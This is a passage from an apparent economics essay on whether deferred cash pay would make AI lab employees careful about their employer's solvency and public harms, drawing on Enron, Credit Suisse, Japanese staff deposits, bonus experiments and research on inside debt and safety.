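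The 10 percent charge was far too small to stop them. Someone who withdrew $400,000 got $360,000. Someone who stayed would get the full $400,000 if Enron survived, but only $80,000 if it failed and creditors recovered 20 percent. Leaving aside taxes and any attempt to recover the money later, withdrawing was the better choice once the chance of bankruptcy passed a certain point:

break-even chance of bankruptcy = charge / (1 − recovery rate)

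That is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5 percent. With a 20 percent charge, similar to the section 409A tax, it would be 25 percent. A charge of that size discourages people from withdrawing over vague worries, but wouldn't stop someone who expected the company to fail within weeks. More importantly, a plan today can't offer the choice without exposing its members to tax penalties.

Enron's bankruptcy froze about $435 million in the deferred accounts, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Favoritism Alleged in Enron Deferred Comp Payouts*, which drew on the Houston Chronicle. About nine tenths of the combined total of paid and frozen money was therefore still at risk when Enron filed. Enron had a rabbi trust for its main plan, but never intended it to cover everything the plan owed. The trust's life insurance policies had a cash value of $25 million in October 2002.

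Current employees fared better than people who had left. Whalley's lawyer said Whalley had been doing his duty to Enron by treating the two groups differently. About 180 former employees whom Enron had refused early withdrawals considered suing. Many retirees said they had never heard of the early-withdrawal option, which Enron added in 1997, and some learned of it only from friends who still worked there. Fox News' *Some Enron Execs Tapped Into Deferred Funds* described one plan member who heard repeatedly that there was "no problem" and was still waiting for a check when Enron filed for bankruptcy.

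Not everyone who withdrew their deferred pay before the bankruptcy kept it. US law lets a bankrupt company's estate recover certain payments made to creditors in the 90 days before the filing, or in the year before it if the creditor was an insider such as a director or officer. The rule is meant to stop a failing company from paying its favorite creditors first. PLANSPONSOR's *Enron Judge Oks Recouping $53M in Deferred Comp Payments* reported that a judge allowed a committee representing Enron's employees to pursue the payments. Most other creditors, who were owed more than $60 billion, stood to recover less than 20 percent at best. The article reported 162 recipients, more than the Joint Committee's staff had counted.

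By May 2006 the committee had reached settlements with 104 people worth more than $36 million to creditors, according to Cooley's *Enron's Employee Committee Reaches Settlement for an Additional $21.1 Million to Creditors* (2006), an account by the lawyers who brought the cases. That is about two thirds of the original payments, although some of the value came from people giving up claims against Enron instead of paying cash. The recovery took more than four years. A non-insider who had withdrawn the money six months before the bankruptcy would probably have kept it.

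Enron's executives gambled despite their deferred pay, but the case is a poor test of the theory. In 2000, the 200 best-paid employees deferred $67 million, nearly half of it belonging to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, and made about $1.2 billion from stock options and restricted stock. With so much more to gain from a rising share price, they would have had little reason to think like creditors, even if they couldn't have withdrawn their deferred pay early.

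### What Credit Suisse staff lost

The best-known example of employees losing bond-linked pay comes from Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank that its rival UBS took over in an emergency deal in March 2023. Since 2014 the bank had paid part of its senior staff's bonuses as "contingent capital awards", whose value was tied to its AT1 bonds. These are risky bonds that regulators can write off in a crisis to strengthen a bank.

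These awards typically made up 10 to 15 percent of a manager's bonus, vested after three years and paid interest twice a year, according to Swissinfo's *Credit Suisse staff prepare to sue regulator Finma over lost AT1 bonuses*. The Swiss Times' *CS employees sue for revoked bonuses* (2023) reported that almost 5,100 employees received them in 2021, the last year the bank granted them. At the end of 2022 the bank owed staff 360 million Swiss francs in these awards. If about 5,100 employees still held them, that averaged around 70,000 francs each.

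On 19 March 2023 FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of 16.5 billion francs. The bank asked FINMA the next day to confirm that the staff awards were exempt, according to finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue*. The Federal Administrative Court's *No appeal filed by Credit Suisse Group AG* gives the bank's argument that the awards had been granted by other companies in the group, not by the parent company that issued the bonds. FINMA refused on 22 March. Credit Suisse decided in May not to appeal, and UBS expected to book a gain of $400 million from the cancellation of the awards.

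About 50 employees had gone to court by the end of that May. The bondholders, who were suing separately, won a partial victory in October 2025, when the Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA's order had lacked a legal basis (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court revoked the order but did not restore the bonds, so it remained unclear who, if anyone, would pay compensation, according to Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025). *The Swiss Job Undone* (Martino, Perotti and Vos, 2026) reports that FINMA announced an appeal. The case was still before the Federal Supreme Court in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

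No reported ruling has restored the staff awards. Even a final victory for the bondholders might not help most employees. Swiss law may limit any compensation to people who appealed, according to the Risk.net article *Credit Suisse AT1 ruling may only benefit a third of bondholders*.

In May 2023 the finance department also cut other deferred bonuses. It canceled outstanding bonuses for the executive board, halved them for managers one level below and cut them by a quarter for the next level, according to The Banker's *Swiss court rules Credit Suisse bonus cuts were unlawful* (2025). The cuts affected about 1,000 people, according to Reuters' *Swiss court rules Credit Suisse bonus cuts were unlawful*. The order, quoted in a judgment of the Federal Administrative Court (2025), covered bonuses that the bank had promised by the end of 2022 but not paid by 21 March 2023.

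Twelve managers challenged these cuts and won in May 2025, according to the Federal Administrative Court's *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025). The judges thought the government could suspend the bonuses during the rescue but not cancel them for good. The Federal Supreme Court overturned that decision in October 2026. It held that banking law gave the government enough authority and that public money should not pay for bonuses from the years in which the crisis developed, according to La Télé's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale* (2026). The court considered it irrelevant that the bank had since repaid the emergency loans.

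| | Awards tied to AT1 bonds | Other deferred bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Who held them | Thousands of senior staff | About 1,000 managers in the top three levels |
| What they lost | Everything | 100, 50 or 25 percent, depending on level |
| Who ordered it | The regulator, March 2023 | The finance department, May 2023 |
| Position in late October 2026 | Not restored; bondholders' case still pending | Supreme Court upheld the cuts |

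Staff lost money on the awards, but in a way that didn't closely match the theory. UBS took over Credit Suisse's ordinary debts, so plain deferred cash would have kept its full value if the government had not intervened. Shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs while employees with bond-linked awards got nothing, which reversed the usual ranking. An award that falls straight to zero also has the weakness that Edmans and Liu found in solvency bonuses.

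The bank failed even though thousands of its senior staff held these awards. This is only weak evidence that such pay doesn't work, because the awards were a small part of each bonus and nobody knows how the same people would have behaved without them. The bonus cuts are more useful as a lesson in drafting contracts. It took the courts almost three and a half years to settle whether the government could cancel that pay. A contract term like the one the Squam Lake group proposed might have answered the question in advance.

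### A pension that survived at United Airlines

United Airlines hired Glenn Tilton as chief executive in September 2002 and agreed to put about $4.5 million in trust to replace retirement benefits he gave up by leaving an oil company. The airline filed for bankruptcy three months later. In May 2005 a judge let United hand its four employee pension plans to the federal pension insurer. The plans were underfunded by $9.8 billion. The insurer expected to cover $6.6 billion of that, leaving about 120,000 workers and retirees to bear the rest. Tilton's $4.5 million was safe, and he was still chief executive when United left bankruptcy in 2006.

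Unlike a rabbi trust, this arrangement kept the money away from the airline's creditors, but employees with such protection usually have to pay income tax as soon as the money vests. Tilton therefore had a large pension but no creditor's reason to fear bankruptcy. A study that counted every executive pension as inside debt would misclassify his.

Companies may be most tempted to add this protection when bankruptcy becomes more likely. In 2002, American Airlines' parent company put $41 million in a protected trust for 45 executives. The chief executive had to resign when this became public the following April, just as unions were agreeing to large pay cuts to keep the airline out of bankruptcy.

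An executive with an unfunded pension can also come through a reorganization without loss. A company in bankruptcy may choose to honor its contracts with managers it wants to keep, and it must then pay what those contracts promise. Retired executives have less to offer the company, so they are more likely to be treated as unsecured creditors. Executives who still make decisions may therefore face less risk of losing their pensions than the law suggests.

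### Terms that would make the loss real

A lab that wanted its staff to bear a creditor's risk would need a contract that rules out these ways of avoiding it. The plan would pay only on fixed dates, and neither the employee nor a committee of managers could bring a payment forward. It should probably not pay out early after a takeover either, although section 409A allows it. Otherwise, staff at a struggling lab could collect in full by helping to sell it to a richer rival.

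The contract would also have to rule out side guarantees, such as a trust beyond the creditors' reach or a promise by an investor to pay if the lab can't. Employees could still protect themselves by buying insurance against the lab's default, or by betting against its bonds if it has any. The lab could ban this, as many companies ban staff from hedging their shares, but it would have trouble checking employees' private accounts.

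Replacement awards are the hardest problem, because a company needs its best people most when it is failing. Just before its bankruptcy, Enron paid about $105 million in bonuses to some 584 employees, who had to stay for 90 days or repay the money plus a 25 percent penalty. The bonuses were meant to keep people rather than replace lost deferred pay, but that difference would matter little to someone who received one. UBS could likewise have used part of its $400 million gain to compensate the Credit Suisse staff it most wanted to keep.

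Since 2005, US law has largely barred bankrupt companies from paying retention bonuses to insiders, unless the person has a genuine job offer elsewhere. Companies get around this by paying the bonuses before they file for bankruptcy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that 42 companies that went bankrupt in fiscal year 2020 had paid 223 executives about $165 million in retention bonuses, some only two days before filing. The restriction doesn't cover ordinary researchers, so a bankrupt lab could ask the court for permission to pay them retention bonuses.

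A lab could promise in advance not to compensate anyone for lost deferred pay, and could let its lenders enforce that promise, but this wouldn't stop competitors from doing so. If a leading lab failed while AI researchers were still scarce, another company could hire its best people with signing bonuses larger than the deferred pay they had lost. Researchers who expected this would have little to fear from the failure.

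## Experiments and staff data: how people below the top respond to deferred pay

Employees who know they could lose their deferred pay might still work exactly as before. Most research on whether inside debt changes behavior concerns chief executives, who can steer a whole company. There is less evidence on other employees, and much of it comes from laboratory experiments. The best field data come from a savings scheme at Japanese companies.

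Experiments are useful because company records rarely show what an individual employee chose. Bank of England staff wrote in *Does the bonus cap work?* (Bank Underground, 2023) that no study had clearly identified how Europe's bonus limit affected individual bankers' risk-taking. In a given year, only about 4 percent of the major risk-takers who received bonuses were close to the limit.

### The Bank of England experiments

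*How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people picked one of six investments. They first invested an imaginary inheritance, for no pay, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. They then invested for an imaginary bank and could earn real cash. One group got a bonus proportional to any gain and paid nothing for a loss. A second group had the same bonus up to a ceiling. The third group's bonus was subject to malus, which meant they lost it if the investment failed in the following period.

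A later article, *Changing risk-taking*, almost certainly covers the same experiment, because its group sizes match the percentages that Harris and colleagues reported. The article describes 173 participants, with an average age of 26, recruited from a university's volunteer pool and its master's programs in finance and management. Each received £10 for taking part and up to £32 in bonuses, for an average total of £19.46.

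One of the investments had an 85 percent chance of earning the bank £2 million and a 15 percent chance of losing £1 million. The table compares it with an invented option that has a 40 percent chance of earning £5 million and a 60 percent chance of losing £3 million. The bonus is £1 for every £1,000 the bank gains, and the ceiling is £4,000. Under malus, the investment must succeed two years in a row. Participants received a thousandth of these bonuses in cash.

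| | Option from the experiment | Invented riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's average gain in the first year | £1,550,000 | £200,000 |
| Average proportional bonus | £1,700 | £2,000 |
| Average bonus with a ceiling | £1,700 | £1,600 |
| Average bonus with malus | £1,445 | £800 |

Someone who cares only about the average bonus would choose the riskier option under the proportional scheme and the safer one under the other two. People's choices followed this pattern. Those with the proportional bonus took more risk than they had with the inheritance, while the other two groups chose high-risk investments less often.

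When the researchers paid a bonus only for hitting a high target, all three groups moved toward riskier investments, and the remaining differences between them were not statistically significant. The exercise price of a new stock option is a similar target. The comparison is loose because the experiment applied the target and the malus to the same bonus, but it suggests that a small amount of deferred cash may do little to restrain someone who also holds a large option grant.

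Harris and colleagues also measured effort by letting participants solve tedious sums to uncover up to 24 more investments. In a conference poster, they report that the average person attempted 11.5 sums with the proportional bonus, 10.3 with malus and 8.8 with the ceiling. In the group with the ceiling, 19 percent attempted none, compared with 9 percent for the proportional bonus and 7 percent for malus. This is a mild reason to worry that deferred cash could reduce effort, since, like the bonus with a ceiling, it pays nothing extra for excellent results. But only 11 people in the ceiling group attempted no sums, against five and four in the others, so the gap could be chance.

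In 2020 Harris, Tanaka and Soane ran another experiment with 253 participants, who were university students according to a news report by Jones. Participants took more risk when their bonus depended on doing better than their peers, and the ceiling and malus then restrained them much less. They took less risk when the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss.

### Whether the threat of a loss makes people careful

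People usually mind losing a sum of money more than they enjoy gaining the same sum. In a 2012 study, Hossain and List tested this at a Chinese electronics manufacturer. They described the same bonus to some workers as a reward for meeting a target and to others as money they would lose by missing it. Teams produced about 1 percent more when the bonus was described as money they could lose. Employees may likewise think of deferred pay as already theirs and work a little harder to keep it.

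Working harder doesn't necessarily mean taking fewer risks, though. Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) predicts that people will gamble to avoid a sure loss. An employee who is about to forfeit deferred pay may therefore take more risks, much as a manager of a failing firm gambles to save it.

Hartmann and Slapničar (2014), in *An experimental study of the effects of negative, capped and deferred bonuses*, gave 153 students a two-period investment task. The students took more risk under a scheme in which pay varied more and the bonus could be negative. Deferring the bonus did not change their first choices, but it did change how they reacted in the second period to gains or losses in the first. Assel (2020), in *Remuneration for Sustainable Value Creation*, calls this reaction procyclical, meaning that risk-taking grows after good results and shrinks after bad ones. If real employees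 behave the same way, deferral would restrain them least when their company is doing well.

Assel tested more directly whether people would take a last gamble to save deferred pay. Participants had earned a bonus, but some would lose it unless the next period's results met a target. They could try to save it by accepting an investment that threatened the firm's survival. Assel expected deferral to make participants more willing to accept the investment, and a company slogan with a moral message to make them less willing.

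Deferral led people to add more risk to investments already under way, but only when they had seen the moral slogan, which was meant to reduce risk-taking. With new investments, the slogan reduced extreme risk-taking among people with deferred bonuses. Willingness to endanger the firm depended on how strongly each person disliked losses. Some of these differences may be due to chance because the experiment compared so many combinations of conditions, so it gives only weak support to the fear that deferral backfires.

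Assel also describes studies of how people protect their bonuses. Hodge and Winn found that managers who faced repaying a bonus made riskier financial reporting choices if they did not feel responsible for the event that triggered the repayment. Pyzoha found that managers opposed correcting published accounts when a correction would cost them money. An employer that cancels pay after a reported safety failure could face the same problem, because staff would have a reason to dispute the report.

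Deferring a bonus can change people's decisions even without a threat of losing it. In an experiment described in *The effect of bonus deferral on managers’ self-interest*, people whose bonuses came later were more willing to accept an investment that cut their bonus but helped the company. They may have cared less about money they would receive later. If so, delay would also make the threat of losing the money less effective.

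The treatments in these experiments differ from plain deferred cash in important ways.

| Treatment | What it has in common with deferred cash | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the bonus | No extra reward for excellent results | Puts no earned pay at risk |
| Malus after a failed investment | Later failure wipes out pay | The bonus grows with returns, and the loss is total |
| Bonus that requires the team to avoid a loss | Colleagues lose money together | An ordinary loss is enough, even if the firm is solvent |
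| Negative bonus | Bad results cost money | Works like a fine on the person who chose badly |
| Delay alone | The wait | No risk that the employer cannot pay |
| Deferred bonus with a later target | Earned pay is at risk during the wait | A healthy firm can cancel it |

No treatment promised people a fixed sum and then reduced it to what a failing employer could pay. In Edmans and Liu's model, debt is better because its payout varies in this way, so the experiments did not test the main advantage of inside debt. The malus results are better evidence about safety-related forfeiture than about a creditor's claim.

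The small stakes are another limitation, because losing a £5 bonus may feel nothing like losing $100,000 of savings. People tend to be more cautious with larger sums, which could make deferred pay work better outside the laboratory, but real bonuses are also more tempting. The wait in the Bank's experiment was imaginary, and participants didn't have to consider a career, a mortgage or colleagues. Before the experiment, 39 employees of a British financial institution tried the tasks, and their feedback suggested that the choices were reasonably close to those of asset managers. This makes the task more believable, but it doesn't show that bank staff would have chosen as the students did.

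### How heavily people discount late pay

The available figures on how people value deferred pay come mainly from surveys by the consulting firm PwC. In 2012 it questioned more than 1,100 executives and managers in several countries. Fortune's *Time to rethink long term incentives for executives* (2012) reports that they discounted future pay by roughly 30 percent a year, while most companies used 5 percent in their accounts. PwC reported that most executives valued £100 of a typical deferred bonus at £50, and that people under 39 valued it at as little as £33.

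PwC's *The Psychology of Incentives 2024* (2024) puts the British discount at 18 percent a year, little changed from 20 percent in 2012. Deferred pay became much more common over that period, so familiarity does not seem to make people like it more.

An employee who discounts future pay at 18 percent a year values a promise of $100,000 in five years at about $44,000. At 30 percent, the value falls to about $27,000. An employer that can borrow at 5 percent would spend between $1.80 and $2.90 for each dollar of value to the employee. An employer with a young workforce might spend even more.

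Heavy discounting also weakens the incentive to be careful, because someone who values the promise at $27,000 has less reason to worry about losing it than the face amount suggests. The incentive grows as payment approaches, so a lab that wanted a steady effect would have to grant new awards each year.

These rates may be too high for plain deferred cash. The surveys asked about hypothetical choices, and executives have an obvious reason to tell a pay consultant they prefer cash now. Companies can often cancel deferred bonuses, so part of the discount may reflect doubt about being paid. A promise that depended only on the employer's solvency would remove some of that doubt.

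### Executives below the chief

Companies publish pension figures for a few executives besides the chief executive, which lets researchers study a whole top team. In *Executive pensions, compensation leverage, and firm risk*, White (2018) repeated Sundaram and Yermack's analysis of distance to default with these other executives included, using 8,965 yearly records of executives at 272 companies.

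White found that the difference between the chief executive's inside debt and that of the other executives was directly related to the company's risk. The effects of heavily debt-like pay appeared most often where the chief executive and the others had a similar balance of debt and equity, and largely disappeared where the balance differed a lot. The simplest interpretation is that a cautious chief executive can't do much if the other executives would gain from taking risks, and neither can one who favors risk if the others would gain from caution. But companies that treat their executives alike may also differ in other ways, such as being older or more bureaucratic.

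The effects also mostly disappeared when the company had funded the pensions through a rabbi trust. This is surprising, because such a trust gives no protection in bankruptcy. The executives may believe the money is safer than it is. Companies may also be more likely to fund a trust when their executives are already worried, in which case the trust would reflect that worry rather than cause the difference.

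### Japanese employees who lent to their employers

The closest thing to a field test on ordinary staff comes from Japan, where many companies let employees deposit part of their wages with the company at a higher interest rate than banks paid. The government did not insure these deposits. Companies were supposed to secure them, but the penalty for failing to was only 300,000 yen, or about $3,000. If half the staff took part, the average participant had about $15,000 on deposit.

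*Employee Inside Debt and Firm Risk-Taking* (Dasgupta, Lin and colleagues, 2014) studied 2,104 companies from 1998 to 2007. An extra million yen of deposits per employee, or about $10,000, was associated with 15 percent less variance in share returns. For a share with an annual volatility of 30 percent, that would mean a volatility of about 28 percent instead. Companies with more deposits also cut investment more when they expected turbulent markets.

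Safe companies may attract more deposits, so the researchers studied a change in the law. Before April 2003, employees' deposits had priority in a court-supervised reorganization. The new law protected only six months' salary or a third of the deposit, whichever was larger. Employees withdrew money, and almost 20 percent of the remaining schemes closed in the following year, up from an average of about 12 percent. Share variance at companies that had run schemes then rose by about 6 percent relative to other companies, which would raise a volatility of 30 percent to about 31 percent. The increase was more than twice as large at companies where the average deposit had exceeded six months' salary.

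The researchers found no such increase at companies in a keiretsu, a group built around a main bank that often rescued its members. This fits the theory, because employees at those companies could expect a rescue. The researchers also found no effect when they tested 1999 as a made-up date for the new law, which makes a long-term trend a less likely explanation for the result.

This is the best evidence that inside debt held by ordinary staff can make a company more careful, but it doesn't show what would happen if a lab exposed its staff to more default risk. When the new law did that to Japanese employees with deposits at their companies, they withdrew their money instead of watching their employers more closely, so the study measures what happened when employees stopped lending.

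The deposits may also have worked through the threat of withdrawal. Employees could take their money out at any time, and a wave of withdrawals would have warned outside lenders that something was wrong. In a 2019 version of the paper, Dasgupta and colleagues argue that deposits help reveal a company's risks as well as restrain them. Members of a deferred cash plan could not make the same threat, because the plan has to forbid early withdrawal to keep them exposed to loss.

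Managers, rather than the depositors, may have become careful. Many Japanese directors had risen from the ranks, and losing their colleagues' savings would have destroyed trust inside the company. If that explains the result, staff deposits can reduce risk even when depositors do nothing. The same might happen at a company whose leaders care about their employees, but it would depend on those leaders rather than on the staff's financial incentives.

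### Staff pensions and stock

Evidence from other kinds of staff pay is less direct. Dasgupta and colleagues cite research by Chang, Kang and Zhang, which found that companies with larger pension fund shortfalls paid lower premiums for takeovers and were less likely to buy businesses in unrelated industries. This could reflect pressure from worried employees, but a company that owes its pension fund money also has less to spend. Buying an unrelated business also often makes creditors safer, so it isn't clear that creditors would want companies to avoid such deals.

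Bova and colleagues, also cited in the Japanese study, found that employee share ownership was associated with lower risk at American companies. Employees already depend on the company for their jobs and may have skills that are worth less elsewhere, so they have reasons to dislike risk however they are paid. Options seem to have a different effect. In *Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation* (2015), Chang, Fu and colleagues found that companies innovated more when ordinary staff held options, mainly because options encouraged risk-taking. The relation was stronger where employees were less able to leave the effort to others.

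### The free-rider problem

An employee who holds deferred cash bears the full loss on their own claim but usually has little influence on whether the company fails. Suppose ten engineers each hold $100,000 of deferred cash and would lose $70,000 of it in a bankruptcy. Each can earn a $500 bonus for finishing early by skipping a safety check. Each skipped check raises the chance that the company fails by 0.1 percentage points, a generous estimate of one engineer's influence.

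For an engineer deciding alone, skipping the check brings $500 and costs 0.1 percent of $70,000, or $70 on average. The engineer skips it. If all ten do the same, the chance of failure rises by a full percentage point, and each of them loses $700 on average to gain $500. All ten would be better off if they all did the checks, but each still gains by being the one who doesn't. Economists call this the free-rider problem. In general, an individual's own claim makes skipping unattractive only if:

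rise in the chance of failure × loss on the claim > gain from skipping

Raising the claim enough to satisfy this condition would be expensive, because each engineer would need more than $714,000 of deferred cash to outweigh a $500 bonus. If 5,300 people held $100,000 each, one skipped check would cost the group $371,000 on average, of which the engineer who skipped it would bear only $70.

The ten engineers can solve the problem by deciding together. If they vote on whether everyone should do the checks, each compares a $700 loss with a $500 gain and votes for the checks. They then need to notice and discourage cheating. Dasgupta and colleagues cite unions and Japanese firms' practice of involving lower-level staff in decisions as ways for employees to act together. The team-loss result in the second Bank of England experiment also suggests that shared consequences can reduce risk-taking.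 But one person's bad choice affects a small team far more than a company with thousands of employees.

Knowing what colleagues do is not enough by itself to change most people's choices. In PwC's 2024 survey, participants chose between £6,750 for certain and three attempts at an even chance of £5,250. When PwC told them that a competitor had taken the gamble, only 2 percent of those who had preferred the certain sum switched. Information matters more when people compete for pay. *Peer information and risk taking under competitive and non competitive pay schemes* (Brown, Ryvkin and Brookins, 2017) found that rewards based on relative performance were associated with less risk-taking when people knew nothing about their peers, but more when they could see their peers' choices or results. An employer that ranks its engineers against each other could therefore undo the benefit of letting them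 see each other's work.

Peer pressure also depends on what else colleagues own. Suppose each of the ten engineers holds $1 million of stock, and skipping a check to finish early raises the share price by 0.1 percent on average, even after allowing for the greater chance of failure. Each skipped check then adds an average of $1,000 to the value of every engineer's stock and takes $70 from the expected value of their deferred cash, so the engineers would have a reason to press each other to skip checks.

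## Harm to outsiders: whether financial caution brings safer conduct

Deferred cash would at most make employees careful about their employer's solvency, while the public worries that the company's products will hurt people. The two concerns overlap only when harming outsiders leaves the company unable to pay its debts, whether through damages, fines, lost customers or an order to close.

Large companies can survive doing a lot of harm to outsiders. BP had to pay more than $18.7 billion over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, and Volkswagen's shares lost about $30 billion in value after regulators caught it cheating on emissions tests, according to Chen, He and Krishnan's *Does CEO debt-like compensation mitigate corporate social irresponsibility?* (2023). Shareholders lost heavily, but both companies kept paying their debts, so an employee waiting for plain deferred cash would have lost nothing.

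Harm can also be profitable. Suppose a company with $100 million of assets and $60 million of debts can earn $50 million through misconduct, with a one in three chance of a $75 million fine. The average fine is $25 million, so the company gains $25 million on average. If it is fined, it still has $75 million, enough to pay every creditor, so someone who holds only deferred cash has no financial reason to object.

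Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, modeled companies in this position and cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are detected. In their model, the company pays its manager in stock and designs the contract to maximize profit after fines. A larger fine reduces misconduct if the contract stays the same, but the company can undo much or all of that effect by rewriting the contract. If the authorities fine the manager personally, the company can grant the manager more shares or cover the fine. A lab's shareholders could similarly weaken the effect of deferred cash by adding enough stock to outweigh it.

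### The judgment-proof problem

Some harms are so large that the company can't pay all the damages it owes. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A company with $100 million in assets that causes $1 billion of harm loses at most $100 million, so neither its owners nor its creditors have a financial reason to consider the other $900 million.

The table shows what happens to an employee whom this firm owes $100,000 in deferred cash. The assumptions are that the firm has $60 million of ordinary unsecured debts, including the deferred cash, that a court awards the victims full damages, and that the victims rank equally with the other creditors.

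| Harm the firm causes | Employee receives | Victims' unpaid losses |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $100,000 | $0 |
| $100 million | $62,500 | $37.5 million |
| $1 billion | $9,400 | $906 million |
| $10 billion | $1,000 | $9.9 billion |

The employee loses nothing in the smallest of these disasters, because shareholders absorb the whole loss. The largest does $9 billion more harm than the one before it, but the employee loses only another $8,400. Deferred cash therefore gives employees a strong reason to avoid bankrupting the firm, but very little reason to limit harm beyond the point of bankruptcy.

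If a safety measure would remove a 1 percent chance of the $1 billion disaster, society should be willing to pay up to $10 million for it. The shareholders, who have $40 million to lose, would pay only $400,000. A manager who held equal fractions of the firm's shares and debt would also count the lenders' losses, and would approve the measure if it cost less than about $940,000. Inside debt would then correct the conflict between owners and lenders but leave more than nine tenths of the gap between the firm and the public.

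A manager with a much larger share of the debt would go further, because the shareholders pay for the safety measure while the creditors benefit from it. A manager with 1 percent of the shares would approve the measure at $10 million only if the firm owed that manager almost 18 percent of its debt. Someone with deferred cash and no shares would favor the measure at nearly any price the firm could afford. The overcaution that worries shareholders could therefore be useful to the public. However, this person would be just as willing to overspend on preventing a bankruptcy that hurt nobody else, such as one caused by falling behind rivals.

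An AI lab could realistically cause more harm than it could pay for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The $131 billion that Anthropic has on hand would cover the hurricane damage but less than 1 percent of the pandemic's cost.

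### Studies of inside debt and harm to others

Workplace injuries are a useful test because American employers often pay for them through insurance. *CEO inside debt and employee workplace safety* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2023) used injury records from individual workplaces and found fewer injuries and illnesses at companies whose chief executives held more inside debt. It also found some evidence that these executives spent more on safety.

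The relation was stronger at companies whose insurance premiums responded more to injury claims, as one would expect if executives cared about injuries because of the cost. It was weaker at companies with more secured debt, perhaps because secured lenders would take most of the assets in a bankruptcy and leave the executive little to protect. But a cautious executive might also run a safer workplace for reasons unrelated to pay.

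Outside lenders, by contrast, can make workplaces less safe. In *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023) studied companies that broke a loan condition, which gives the lender more power over them. Injuries and illnesses became more frequent when lenders gained power, especially at companies short of money or with a less active union. The study used regression discontinuity, which compares companies just on either side of the point at which a violation occurs. These companies should otherwise be similar, so the study offers better evidence of cause than most studies of inside debt.

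The two findings can both be true. A lender who wants repayment soon benefits from cutting the safety budget, because the savings arrive now and most of the injuries come later. A chief executive whose pension is ten years away has more reason to worry about those later injuries and what they will cost the company. If that explains the difference, deferred cash would encourage safety less as the payment date approached, and might encourage cuts to safety spending at a lab running out of money.

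Pollution research shows a similar split. Lyu, Shan and Tang (2025) found in *Does traditional debt financing hurt the environment?* that companies polluted more after issuing ordinary debt. But Benlemlih, Li and Assaf (2022), in *Executive compensation and environmental performance*, linked inside debt to better environmental scores at 1,156 American companies from 2002 to 2016. Companies whose chief executive had as much inside debt as equity scored about 3 points higher out of 100, on both resource use and emissions, than companies whose chief executive had no inside debt.

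When Benlemlih and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, the difference shrank to about 1 point, so most of the original relation came from lasting differences between companies. The scores count a company's stated commitment as well as its results. The researchers mention a check against government data on toxic releases, which would be more convincing, but they include no table of the results.

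Chen and colleagues used an index of news coverage of environmental, social and governance incidents instead of companies' own reports. Among 462 American companies from 2008 to 2015, they found less coverage where the company owed its chief executive more relative to its assets. An increase of one standard deviation in this "inside debt" was associated with an index score about 3 percent lower.

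That estimate is much weaker than it looks. The chief executive's inside debt was less than 0.14 percent of assets at three quarters of the companies, but the standard deviation was 16.5 percent of assets. Given the average of 0.53 percent, at least one record must show inside debt of about five times the company's assets. That record is either a mistake or from a company with hardly any assets left. For a more ordinary difference in inside debt, the same estimate implies that a company three quarters of the way up the ranking would score only about 0.02 percent lower than one a quarter of the way up.

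Their other results are discouraging for a plan that covers staff. Among executives other than the chief executive and the chief financial officer, more inside debt was associated with more incidents. Chen and colleagues suggest that shareholders push for risk and these executives lack the power to resist. They also found no significant relation between incidents and chief executives' deferred pay excluding pensions, possibly because executives invest some of that pay in company shares. The same extreme records may have distorted these results, so they don't establish that inside debt makes junior executives more dangerous.

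*CEO inside debt and corporate social responsibility* reports that inside debt was associated with better ratings in all five areas the paper examined, including products and employee relations. There seems to be no study of inside debt and product recalls, which would measure danger to customers more directly. The nearest evidence is research on stock options, summarized by NC State, which found that food, drink and medical device companies were more likely to have recalls when options made up a larger share of their chief executive's pay.

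Pay that rises steeply with company performance may also encourage lawbreaking. Minor (2016), in *Executive Compensation and Misconduct*, found that it can raise the odds of breaking environmental law by 40 to 60 percent and more than double the size of the harm. This makes it harder to interpret studies that measure inside debt relative to equity, as Benlemlih and colleagues did, because a high ratio can mean either a large pension or few shares. If having few shares explains the better conduct, a lab would gain more from reducing stock grants than from adding deferred cash on top of them.

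### Bankers who could lose their own property

Deferred cash puts only part of a person's pay at risk, whereas some nineteenth-century bankers had to help cover their bank's losses from their own wealth. Shareholders of American national banks, for example, had double liability. If the bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to another $100.

Changes in marriage law let researchers test whether this kind of exposure made bankers careful. A husband's creditors could once generally claim property that his wife brought to the marriage. New laws protected her property, so a banker who married after they took effect had less to lose than one who had married earlier. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks run by the two groups in New England between 1867 and 1880.

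Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their own capital and were slower to admit losses. They made more loans that were risky or fraudulent, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later were probably also younger, but age alone would not explain why the effects were largest among those whose liability had fallen the most.

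In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Koudijs and colleagues found no sign that greater liability had made banks too timid to finance useful investment. They studied the adoption of steam power, a new technology with high upfront costs, among about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census. Manufacturers in counties with more bank capital used steam power more, but whether the local bank presidents had married before or after the laws changed made no difference.

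This is better evidence that exposure to loss changes behavior than most research on modern pensions, because legislators rather than banks changed what the bankers stood to lose. But the bankers faced a much harsher threat than losing deferred cash, and in banking, avoiding default usually protects the public too.

Personal liability would have less effect at an AI lab, even on its founders. A disaster that bankrupted Anthropic would also wipe out the fortunes its founders hold in company stock. Admati and colleagues also point out that companies commonly agree to cover their managers' legal costs or buy insurance for them, which would remove much of the threat.

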